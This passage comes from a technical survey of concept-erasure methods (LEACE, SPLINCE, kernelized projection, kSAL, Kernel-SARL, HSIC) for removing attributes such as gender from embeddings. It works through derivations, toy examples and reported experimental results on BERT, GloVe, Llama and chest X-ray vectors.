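Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies from *Bias in Bios*, represented by the last layer of a frozen BERT. They measured the accuracy of a logistic regression probe for gender and the mean squared change to the vectors. INLP and R-LACE deleted between 1 and 100 dimensions, while LEACE deleted one. Only LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy to chance with a small change to the vectors, but R-LACE came close. *LEACE* describes R-LACE's solution as very close to its own, so requiring an orthogonal projection seems to have made little difference on these vectors.

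LEACE was also about 100 times faster than INLP and R-LACE, though the paper gives no times in seconds and no separate figures for the two slower methods. LEACE is faster because it needs only one pass through the data to compute the covariances, followed by one matrix decomposition. INLP trains a new classifier in every round, and R-LACE takes thousands of gradient steps, each with its own eigenvalue calculation.

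A profession classifier trained on the original vectors lost two points of accuracy, and refitting it recovered less than half of the loss. Refitting also brought back much of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession:

| Vectors and classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
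| After LEACE, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Without refitting, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. (Ravfogel and colleagues reported a gap of only 0.029 for frozen BERT before erasure, so the gaps in the two papers are not comparable.)

The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser, because the covariances of new data differ slightly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate how much this matters. If the classes are Gaussian and $p$ is the share of one class among $m$ examples with $d$ dimensions, a linear predictor that knew the remaining difference between the class means would reach an AUC of about

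$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2m\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and equally common classes, this is 0.89 for 1,000 examples and 0.55 for 100,000. A real probe does worse because it has to estimate the difference from its own data. On 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, He and colleagues found that linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs of new people.

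### Regressing out the label itself

LEACE uses the prediction $\hat y$ because it does not know the label of a new vector. If the label is available, an eraser can regress $x$ on $y$ itself and keep the residual:

$$x\;\longrightarrow\;x-\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)^{-1}\big(y-\mathbb{E}[y]\big).$$

*LEACE* calls this Oracle LEACE and proves that no other way of removing the covariance changes the vectors less. With two equally common classes, Oracle LEACE moves each class halfway toward the other, so that both classes have the same mean.

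In the running example, Oracle LEACE also gives $(n,0)$, because the representation already reveals $y$ exactly. It does better than LEACE if we drop the second coordinate and keep only $y+n$. Any nonzero multiple of $y+n$ covaries with $y$, so LEACE has to replace $y+n$ with a constant, a mean squared change of 2. Oracle LEACE subtracts $y$ and returns $n$, a mean squared change of 1.

However, using the label can add information about it that the original vector did not contain. Suppose that a coordinate is 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men, and otherwise 0. The best guess of gender from this coordinate is right 60% of the time. The class means are 0.6 and 0.4, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 for women and adds 0.1 for men. Women now have the values $-0.1$ and $0.9$, while men have $0.1$ and $1.1$. Both means are 0.5, but a nonlinear predictor can now identify every person's gender. LEACE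 cannot add information about the label because its output depends only on the original vector.

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, found in preliminary experiments that deep networks trained from scratch on the output of Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group therefore recommends Oracle LEACE only for studying frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces it leaves.

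Medical researchers use the same regression under the name post-hoc orthogonalization. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, applied it to vectors from chest X-rays to remove age, sex and race. They put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $E$ and the protected features in the rows of a matrix $F$. They then project each column of $E$, which has one entry per patient, onto the space perpendicular to the columns of $F$. The projection is therefore orthogonal in the space of patients, not in the space of representations. For new images they repeat the calculation with the new patients' features, so the result for one patient depends on who else is in the batch.

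The correction reduced the AUC for predicting sex from 0.979 to 0.507 with vectors from Google's chest X-ray model. On another set, a linear regression explained 53% of the variance in age before the correction and none afterwards. The AUC for predicting disease changed little, ranging from a loss of 1.39% to a gain of 1.83%. But Weber and colleagues tested only linear models, and they corrected the test images using the test patients' own features, which almost guarantees that linear traces are removed.

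He and colleagues used a nonlinear probe and found that orthogonalization could make leakage worse. Their concept was whether an X-ray shows a chest tube, and the task was to detect a collapsed lung. The two are strongly associated: about 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network predicted the tube with the following AUC:

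| Model that produced the vectors | Original vectors | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

Much of the average difference between images with and without a tube comes from the diagnosis. Orthogonalization subtracts the whole difference, so among patients with the same diagnosis, it shifts images with a tube too far, and this shift distinguishes them from images without one. Task-conditional LEACE, also proposed by He and colleagues, instead removes the covariance within each diagnosis.

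### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE limits the total change but does not consider which information a task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to protect the task. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), solves

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Px-x\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=0,\quad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,t)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,t),$$

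where $t$ is the task label. The solution again whitens the vectors, projects them and undoes the whitening, but now the projection in the middle is usually oblique too. It sends $K_y$ to zero and leaves $K_t$ unchanged, as well as everything perpendicular to both. A solution exists only if the spans of $K_y$ and $K_t$ share no direction. If $K_y$ and $K_t$ are perpendicular, SPLINCE is the same as LEACE.

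With the task $t=(n+y)/\sqrt2$ from the regression approach, SPLINCE turns the running example into

$$(y+n,\;y)\;\longrightarrow\;(2n,\;n).$$

This has no covariance with $y$ and the same covariance with $t$ as the original vector. Half of $t$'s variance came from $y$, so SPLINCE doubles the contribution of $n$ to replace the lost covariance. The mean squared change is 4, twice that of LEACE.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that any linear map that keeps one direction and deletes another must stretch some vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. This factor is 3.2 in the running example, where $\rho=0.95$, and 7.1 when $\rho=0.99$. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the vectors, and report that it sometimes fails when applied to a network's middle layers.

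### When the choice of projection affects predictions

Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE if one refits a linear layer without regularization. Both methods send the same subspace to zero, so if the loss has a unique minimum, the refitted layers make identical predictions. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUC of retrained linear predictors differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

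Regularization breaks this equivalence because it penalizes large weights, and a regression can use smaller weights when the eraser leaves $n$ larger. Suppose a regression predicts $t$ by minimizing the mean squared error plus the squared length of its weight vector. Without the penalty, the coefficient for $n$ would be the same after all three erasers. The penalty shrinks it to 33% of that value after mean projection, 50% after LEACE and 83% after SPLINCE.

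The choice also matters if nobody refits the layer, but here squared error favors LEACE. Let $\theta^{\top}x$ be the least-squares prediction of $t$ from the original vectors. Its residual is uncorrelated with every coordinate, so erasure increases the mean squared error by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta^{\top}x-\theta^{\top}Px)^2\big].$$

LEACE minimizes this for every $\theta$, because it changes every linear function of $x$ as little as the constraint allows. In the running example, the original layer predicts $t$ perfectly. Its error is 0.5 after LEACE, 0.625 after mean projection, and 1 after SPLINCE, which is no better than a constant guess. So preserving the covariance with a task does not guarantee good predictions from a frozen layer.

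In their first experiment, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell professors from other people in *Bias in Bios*, removed gender from its representations, and refitted the last layer with regularization. They varied how strongly profession and gender were correlated in the training data, but removed the correlation from the test data. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE and SAL, both overall and on the group with the lowest accuracy. It had a similar advantage when the task was to detect toxic comments and the removed concept was the comments' language.

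The second experiment used Llama language models without retraining them. The prompts mentioned a profession, such as "the plumber wanted that", and the models assigned probabilities to "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score ("plumber" is stereotypically male) and a factual score ("waitress" is female by definition). Holstege and colleagues removed the stereotype score and preserved the covariance with the factual score. They then measured how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she".

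All three erasers reduced the stereotype multiplier from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. They differed much more in the factual multiplier:

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SAL, the orthogonal projection, lost the most factual information in every model, which is the clearest sign that requiring orthogonality does harm in a frozen network. SPLINCE retained the most, but on the two Llama 2 models it raised the factual information above its original value, much as it doubled $n$ in the running example. On Llama 3 it lost about 30% of the factual information.

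The third experiment used WinoBias, where each sentence contains two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to name the profession the pronoun refers to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three Llama models, especially when the correct answer went against the stereotype. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory that predicts when SPLINCE will outperform LEACE.

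### The linear methods side by side

The guarantees in the table apply to the data used for fitting. "Concept" and "task" refer to the labels needed for fitting, and only Oracle LEACE also needs the concept label of every new vector.

| Method | Allowed map | Quantity optimized | Labels needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Orthogonal projection, one classifier at a time | Loss of the current linear classifier | Concept | Disables the classifiers it has trained, but not all others |
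| R-LACE | Orthogonal projection that deletes $k$ dimensions | Loss of the best linear adversary | Concept | None, because the gradient search may stop at a poor solution |
| Mean projection | Orthogonal projection that deletes one dimension | None, since a formula gives the direction | Concept, two classes | Linear guardedness |
| SAL | Orthogonal projection that deletes $n$ dimensions | Covariance with the labels | Concept | Linear guardedness if $n$ is the rank of the covariance |
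| Spectral-ARL | Any linear map to a shorter vector | Weighted squared errors of task and adversary | Concept and task | Best trade-off for the chosen $\lambda$, with complete linear removal only at the limit |
| LEACE | Any linear map plus a constant | Mean squared change | Concept | Linear guardedness with the smallest change |
| Oracle LEACE | Any function of the vector and its label | Mean squared change | Concept, also at the time of use | Linear guardedness, but nonlinear leakage can rise |
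| SPLINCE | Any linear map plus a constant | Mean squared change | Concept and task | Linear guardedness and unchanged covariance with the task |

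## Can kernels remove what linear methods leave behind?

Linear erasure makes the class means equal, but classes with the same mean can still differ in other ways. Suppose the representation is a single number $x$ and two classes are equally common. In both classes $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0, but its variance is 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. The class is already linearly guarded, so LEACE would leave $x$ unchanged. Yet large values of $x$, whether positive or negative, mostly belong to the second class. The two densities are equal where

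$$x^2=\tfrac94\ln 3\approx 2.47,$$

so the best rule is to guess the second class whenever $|x|$ exceeds 1.57. The rule is right for 88% of the first class and 60% of the second, or 74% overall.

This rule is nonlinear in $x$ but linear in $x^2$, which averages 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. A linear predictor can learn the rule if it receives $x^2$ as an extra coordinate. Similarly, an eraser can compute nonlinear features first and then apply linear erasure to them.

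Kernels make this practical when there are too many features to write out. A kernel $\kappa(a,b)$ is a similarity function that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, $\Phi(a)$ and $\Phi(b)$. For single numbers, the kernel $(1+ab)^2=1+2ab+a^2b^2$ is the inner product of $(1,\sqrt2\,a,\,a^2)$ and $(1,\sqrt2\,b,\,b^2)$. For GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates, the kernel $(1+a^{\top}b)^2$ has 45,451 features, but computing it takes only one inner product of the original vectors, plus an addition and a squaring. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|a-b\|^2)$, has infinitely many features.

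### The projection game in feature space

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and his co-authors play the game behind R-LACE on $\Phi(x)$ instead of $x$. They hypothesized that for some kernel, this would hide gender from every nonlinear predictor. The eraser deletes one direction $w$ of the feature space, and the adversary computes its score with a weight vector $\theta$:

$$\max_{w}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\;\langle\theta,\,P_w\Phi(x_n)\rangle\big),$$

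where $P_w$ projects onto everything perpendicular to $w$.

Both $w$ and $\theta$ may have infinitely many coordinates, but each only needs to be a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. Suppose $w$ had a part outside the span of these vectors. The projection would then shrink the data along one direction instead of flattening it, and the adversary could undo the shrinking with larger weights. The eraser therefore loses nothing by choosing $w$ within the span. The erased training features then lie in the span too, so any part of $\theta$ outside it has no effect on the scores. (The published proof reaches the same conclusion, but it sets a cross term to zero that is generally not zero.)

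We can now write $w=\sum_n a_n\Phi(x_n)$ and $\theta=\sum_n b_n\Phi(x_n)$, so the players choose $N$ numbers each. Let $K$ be the $N\times N$ matrix of similarities between training examples, and let $k(z)$ hold the similarities between a vector $z$ and each of them. The adversary's score for $z$ is

$$b^{\top}k(z)-\frac{(b^{\top}Ka)\,(a^{\top}k(z))}{a^{\top}Ka}.$$

This expression contains only similarities and no feature vectors. Ravfogel and his co-authors evaluate it in a form that takes on the order of $N^4$ operations, which they consider infeasible for more than a few hundred examples. For the 7,350 GloVe words in their training set, $N^4$ is about $3\times10^{15}$. But the numerator is a product of two sums, and computing them separately reduces the number of operations to the order of $N^2$.

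Their own remedy was the Nyström approximation, which replaces the full feature space with a small one. In its usual form, one picks $L$ training examples as landmarks. Let $K_L$ be the matrix of similarities between the landmarks, and let $k_L(x)$ hold the similarities between $x$ and each landmark. The new features are

$$\tilde\Phi(x)=K_L^{-1/2}\,k_L(x).$$

Their inner products equal the kernel exactly for pairs of landmarks and approximately for other pairs. In the variance example, three landmarks would reproduce the kernel $(1+ab)^2$ exactly for every pair, because its feature space has only three dimensions.

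With $L=1024$, each word becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the game is linear again. The team solved it with the alternating steps of R-LACE, using 35,000 batches of 256 words, and kept the projection that most reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier. (They call the relaxed game convex–concave, which is wrong for the same reason as in the linear case.) The method worked within the feature space, where a new linear classifier trained on the erased features predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the majority class.

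### Mapping the result back to the original space

Most uses of a word vector require a vector in the original space, not 1,024 kernel features. One therefore has to find a pre-image, which is a vector $x'$ whose features $\tilde\Phi(x')$ match the erased features $P\tilde\Phi(x)$. The team trained a neural network $f$ with two hidden layers to produce it, by minimizing

$$\big\|P\tilde\Phi(x)-\tilde\Phi(f(x))\big\|^2+\big\|(I-P)\,\tilde\Phi(f(x))\big\|^2 .$$

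The first term rewards the network for matching the erased features. The second penalizes any component its output still has along the deleted direction. The network adds its result to the original vector, so it only has to learn what to change.

An exact pre-image usually does not exist. In the variance example, the kernel $(1+ab)^2$ gives the features $(1,\sqrt2\,x,\,x^2)$, and only the last one covaries with the class. Deleting it leaves $(1,\sqrt2\,x,\,0)$. A number with these features would have to equal $x$ and have a square of zero, which is possible only for $x=0$. The best compromise under the objective above is the number $x'$ that satisfies

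$$x'+2x'^3=x .$$

This turns 3 into 1 and 0.75 into 0.5. Large values shrink more than small ones, so the two classes become more alike. But the map is invertible, so anyone can compute $x$ from $x'$. A threshold on $x'^2$ at 0.56 still identifies the class 74% of the time, even though $x'^2$ is the feature the eraser was meant to neutralize. An eraser that returned only the sign of $x$ would hide the class completely, because positive and negative values are equally likely in both classes.

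*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) raises a related objection to another family of nonlinear erasers, which disperse the vectors within each class. Erasure requires a non-invertible function, but these methods learn invertible functions that training makes only nearly non-invertible.

On GloVe, the relative squared error of the pre-images averaged 1.8% and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%. The concept may occupy an even smaller part of the features than this. The team scaled the word vectors to length one and used kernels such as $(0.1\,a^{\top}b+1)^2$. For this kernel, the squared length of a feature vector is $1.1^2=1.21$. The constant contributes 1, the linear features 0.2 and the quadratic features 0.01, so every quadratic feature of a pre-image could be wrong and the error would still be about 1%.

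### Results on GloVe

The team tried linear, polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace and sigmoid kernels, and two mixtures of them. The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but measures distance by the sum of absolute differences, and the sigmoid kernel is $\tanh(\gamma\,a^{\top}b+\alpha)$. One mixture had equal weights, and an algorithm chose the weights of the other to suit gender prediction. Before erasure, classifiers using every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

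They then trained probes on the pre-images. The second column below gives the accuracy of a support vector machine with the same kernel and settings as the eraser, averaged over several settings. The remaining columns give the accuracy of probes with fixed settings, which differed from the eraser's even when the kind of kernel was the same. The neural network had one hidden layer of 128 units.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
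|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 57% | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 97% |

Erasure protected reasonably well against probes that used the same kernel as the eraser, but almost any other nonlinear probe recovered gender. The neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Nonlinear erasure was hardly better than linear erasure against these probes, as the first row shows, and slightly worse against the linear probe.

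Accuracy for the same kernel varied widely with $\gamma$, which the averages don't show. For polynomial kernels of degree 3, it was 49% with $\gamma=0.05$ but between 88% and 93% with $\gamma=0.15$. For the Gaussian kernel, it was 49% with $\gamma=0.1$, 68% with $\gamma=0.15$ and 89% with $\gamma=0.2$. A larger $\gamma$ gives nonlinear features more weight, so the method protected best where the kernel was closest to linear.

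Stereotyped associations fell about equally for linear and nonlinear kernels. In the WEAT test that compares science with art, the standardized difference $d$ dropped from 1.56 to 0.74 with the linear kernel and to between 0.71 and 0.75 across all kernels. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* cites an earlier attempt by Vargas and Cotterell to kernelize the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which also did not improve on the linear version.

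The pre-images preserved most other information. The correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. Most nearest neighbors stayed the same, and "gender" still had "male" and "age" among its three closest words. On BERT vectors from *Bias in Bios*, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from 76.9% to 74.2%. This experiment did not measure how much gender information remained.

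### Why the protection did not transfer

The team attributes the failure to differences between feature spaces. Changing the kernel or its settings changes the features, so removing what makes gender linearly predictable in one space need not remove it in another. This is true in general but cannot explain the results for polynomial kernels of degree 3. All kernels of the form $(\gamma\,a^{\top}b+\alpha)^3$, with positive $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, have the same features: a constant, the coordinates, and the products of two or three coordinates. The settings change only the scale of each feature, so if none of the features helped a linear predictor at one scale, none would help at another.

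After erasure with $\gamma=0.05$, a probe with the same kernel reached 49% accuracy, but one with $\gamma=0.5$ reached 98% on the same vectors, so gender was still present in the degree-3 features. The first probe probably missed it because support vector machines penalize large weights. Products of three coordinates contribute 1,000 times more to the kernel at $\gamma=0.5$ than at $\gamma=0.05$, so the first probe would need very large weights to use them.

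The sigmoid probe fits this explanation. It used the kernel $\tanh(0.01\,a^{\top}b)$, which is almost the linear kernel divided by 100 for vectors of about length one. It scored 49% in every case, whereas the linear probe scored between 54% and 65%. This gap would be expected if both probes had the same penalty on weights, though the team found it surprising. Some of the apparent protection against the same kernel may therefore reflect a weak probe. Similarly, in experiments by Akbari and colleagues, neural networks performed at chance on vectors from which a support vector machine recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy.

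The method appears to fail mainly at the pre-image step. After erasure, a linear classifier in the approximate feature space performed at chance, but once the representations were mapped back to the original space, probes with the same kernel reached up to 93% accuracy. The Nyström approximation may explain part of that gap, because the probes used the exact kernel while the eraser used 1,024 approximate features. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

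Theory also suggests that the failure in the Gaussian case comes from the pre-images. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that two distributions with the same average feature vector must be identical. If the pre-images matched the erased features exactly, both classes would have the same average feature vector, and so the same distribution, and no predictor could tell them apart. But exact pre-images are generally impossible for this kernel. Every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, so every feature vector has length 1, and deleting a direction shortens any feature vector that has a component along it. The experiments are therefore evidence against this way of erasing gender, but not a clean test of the hypothesis that a suitable kernel captures all of it.

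### kSAL: staying in the feature space

Passing the erased features directly to later classifiers avoids the pre-image problem. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) does this with kSAL, the kernel version of Spectral Attribute Removal, which deletes the directions of the feature space that covary most with the concept.

Let $F$ be the matrix whose columns are the centered feature vectors of the training examples, so that $K=F^{\top}F$, and let $K_y$ be the matrix of inner products between their centered labels. The directions to delete are the eigenvectors of $FK_yF^{\top}$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the much smaller matrix $K_yK$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

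$$FK_yF^{\top}(Fv)=F\,(K_yKv)=\lambda\,Fv,$$

so $Fv$ is one of these directions. (The paper prints the product of the two matrices in the opposite order.) For a concept with two classes, the only relevant $v$ is the vector of centered labels. The deleted direction $Fv$ then points along the difference between the class means in feature space, so kSAL is a kernel version of mean projection. It reaches by formula what the projection game looks for by gradient steps.

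Shao and colleagues tested kSAL on the same 15,000 GloVe words, predicting gender with classifiers that used the same kernel as the erasure. Deleting two directions reduced accuracy from 100% to 50.2% with a linear kernel, from 99.9% to 44.5% with a quadratic kernel, and from 95.7% to 50.2% with a Gaussian kernel. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after ordinary SAL had deleted 30 directions. The quadratic result is not quite a success, because the classes were balanced and reversing every prediction would give 55.5% accuracy.

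Deleting only one direction had little effect, although one should be enough for a concept with two classes. This is likely because the covariances were computed from uncentered data, so the first direction mostly reflects the overall mean and the difference between the classes appears only in the second.

The output has almost as many dimensions as there are training examples, and the computation is slow. Shao and colleagues used only 15,000 training examples for their classification tasks and needed about five hours on one processor, whereas ordinary SAL took less than half a second on the full datasets. The effect on fairness was uneven. They measured the gap between groups in how often a classifier correctly identified a given class:

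| Task and kernel | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets, quadratic | 75% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Sentiment of tweets, Gaussian | 76% | 76% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Profession, quadratic | 77% | 77% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Profession, Gaussian | 61% | 68% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Ordinary SAL reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.11 for sentiment and from 0.21 to 0.09 for professions, so the kernels brought no advantage here. In the last row, erasure made the classifier more accurate but less fair. The team called this unexpected and noted that classifiers with the Gaussian kernel overfitted badly.

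kSAL inherits the guarantee that *LEACE* proved for SAL with full rank, but here it covers only linear predictors of the kernel's features, not nonlinear ones. In the variance example, kSAL with the quadratic kernel outputs $\sqrt2\,x$ and a zero. Squaring the first number recovers everything the eraser deleted.

Akbari and colleagues make this objection to both kSAL and the kernelized projection game. They note that linear erasure in feature space would give full independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian. Even Gaussian features are not enough unless the classes also have the same covariance, since $x$ in the variance example is Gaussian in each class. They also tested kSAL and other earlier methods on frozen BERT vectors without using task labels. Even with the method that left the least leakage, a classifier beat chance by 12 points on the DIAL mention task, 9 on the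 sentiment task and 8 on *Bias in Bios*.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes information only with respect to a particular class of predictors. Kernels enlarge that class, but it still does not include all predictors.

### Kernel-SARL: a kernel in the encoder

The regression approach instead uses kernels only to make the eraser more flexible. In Kernel-SARL, the nonlinear version of Spectral-ARL, Sadeghi and colleagues keep the task predictor and the adversary as linear regressors on the eraser's output. Each output is a weighted sum of the similarities between $x$ and the training examples, so the eraser can compute nonlinear functions of $x$ and return a short vector without needing a pre-image.

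The solution has the same form as in the linear case. Let the columns of $L$ be an orthonormal basis for the column space of the centered kernel matrix, and let $\tilde Y$ and $\tilde T$ contain the centered concept and task labels, with one column per example. The best eraser keeps the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues of

$$B=L^{\top}\big(\lambda\,\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y-(1-\lambda)\,\tilde T^{\top}\tilde T\big)L .$$

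The calculation takes time proportional to $N^3$, or less with the Nyström approximation. The four bounds on the trade-off carry over as well.

If the kernel is Gaussian and no two training examples are identical, the kernel matrix has full rank, so $L$ spans every possible set of centered outputs. The training vectors then don't restrict the outputs, and the optimal outputs depend only on the labels. The solution is still exact for the training examples, but its success on new examples depends on how well the kernel interpolates between the training examples.

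How much Kernel-SARL hides from nonlinear predictors depends on the task. Suppose the task in the variance example is to predict $x$. The eraser returns a multiple of $x$, because this serves the task perfectly and has no covariance with the class. The linear adversary cannot predict the class from this output, but a threshold on the output's size still predicts it correctly 74% of the time. If the task is instead to predict the sign of $x$, an eraser with a Gaussian kernel and enough data returns approximately that sign. This hides the class from every predictor, but only because the sign of $x$ does not depend on the class.

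Kernel-SARL worked better in practice than this might suggest. Sadeghi and colleagues first tested it on 4,000 points drawn from four overlapping Gaussian clusters, where the task was to predict a point's shape and the concept to remove was its color. The kernel eraser reduced a logistic regression probe's accuracy on color to 50% and kept more information about shape than the linear eraser did.

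The experiment on face photographs used only 190 images for training and 1,096 for testing. From the original features, a probe recognized the direction of the light with 96% accuracy, and a classifier identified the person with 78%. The linear eraser changed these accuracies to 21% and 81%, and the kernel eraser changed them to 20% and 86%. Chance for the light is 20%, so the kernel eraser fully hid the direction of the light from this probe, and it also made the person easier to identify. On the Adult and German credit data, by contrast, the kernel and linear erasers had identical accuracies.

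The clearest gain came on CIFAR-100, where the task is to predict an image's group and the concept to remove is its exact class. Sadeghi and colleagues applied a polynomial kernel of degree 5 to 64 features from a pretrained network. They measured leakage with two-layer neural network probes, which are stronger than the linear adversary used in training. The kernel eraser achieved much better trade-offs than the linear one and roughly matched deep erasers trained against adversaries as strong as the probes. This is possibly because its output has at most 19 dimensions, all chosen for their value to the task, which leaves less room for nonlinear traces of the concept than a projection that keeps almost every dimension.

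### Where the kernel has to act

A kernel protects against nonlinear predictors that take the eraser's output as input only if it acts on that output. OptNet-ARL meets this condition by giving the adversary a kernel. In the variance example, such an adversary would predict the class from $x$, so the eraser would have to return something else.

| Where the kernel acts | Guarantee | Outcome in the variance example |
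|---|---|---|
| Before a projection, with the features as output (kSAL) | Hides the concept from linear predictors of those features, on the fitted data | The output contains $\sqrt2\,x$, so squaring it reveals the class |
| Before a projection, with a mapping back (kernelized projection game) | None, unless the pre-images are exact | The output is an invertible function of $x$ |
| In the encoder (Kernel-SARL) | Best trade-off against linear regressors on the output, for the training examples | The output is a multiple of $x$ if the task is to predict $x$ |
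| In the adversary (OptNet-ARL) | An exact kernel adversary for each batch, but possibly a poor local optimum for the eraser | The output cannot be $x$, but it can be the sign of $x$ |

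## Can a concept be hidden from every predictor?

Each kernel method hides the concept from a particular class of predictors. An eraser hides it from every predictor only if it makes the altered vector $z$ statistically independent of the label $y$, so that $z$ has the same distribution for every value of $y$.

If $z$ has the same distribution in every class, seeing $z$ does not change the probability of any class, and no predictor can beat the best constant guess under any loss. If the distributions differ, some region of the space contains a larger share of one class than of another. A predictor that outputs the class frequencies inside the region for points there, and the frequencies outside it for all other points, has a lower cross-entropy than any constant guess. It may not improve accuracy, though. If 54% of all biographies are about men, and the share is 51% inside the region and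 60% outside, the best guess is "male" on both sides, so knowing the region does not make the guesses more accurate.

### Measuring dependence without training an adversary

If a function $f$ of the altered vector $z$ and a function $g$ of the label $y$ have nonzero covariance, then $z$ and $y$ are dependent. Akbari and colleagues call such functions witness functions. Whenever $z$ and $y$ are dependent, at least one such pair exists. But searching all functions would fail on finite data, because a function with a sharp peak at every training example can covary with the labels even when $z$ and $y$ are independent.

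A kernel restricts the search to smooth functions. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ be the feature maps of a kernel for $z$ and a kernel for $y$, and let $f(z)=\langle w,\Phi(z)\rangle$ and $g(y)=\langle v,\Psi(y)\rangle$, where $w$ and $v$ have length one. The limit on length keeps $f$ from changing much between vectors with similar features. If $C_{yz}$ holds the covariances between the label features and the vector features, the covariance of $g(y)$ and $f(z)$ is $v^{\top}C_{yz}w$. Its maximum is the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $C_{yz}$. The other singular values give the strengths of further pairs, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) adds up their squares:

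$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,y)=\|C_{yz}\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2 .$$

To estimate HSIC from $n$ examples, one only needs the matrix $K$ of similarities between their vectors and the matrix $L$ of similarities between their labels. With bars for the centered matrices,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}.$$

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when examples with similar labels also tend to have similar vectors. If both kernels are characteristic, the true HSIC is zero only when the vectors and labels are independent. An eraser can reduce HSIC by gradient descent, without an adversary that might lag behind or make training cycle. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC also detects the link between cosines and sines that a squared-error adversary misses.

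For a concept with two classes, HSIC compares average feature vectors. Let $p$ be the share of one class, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average feature vectors of the two classes, and let the label kernel be 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,y)=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2 .$$

The distance $\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|$ is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the earlier example, a single number $x$ has variance 1 in one class and 9 in the other. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$, the average similarity is 0.5774 within the first class, 0.2294 within the second and 0.3015 between them. The squared MMD is $0.5774+0.2294-2(0.3015)=0.204$, and HSIC is one eighth of that, or 0.025. If the eraser returns only the sign of $x$, HSIC drops to zero.

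HSIC also depends on scale. Dividing $x$ by 10 preserves all its information but reduces HSIC about 54-fold, so an eraser could seem to succeed by shrinking its output. Akbari and colleagues therefore normalize the vectors and choose the kernel's width from the typical distance between them, as do Simai and colleagues.

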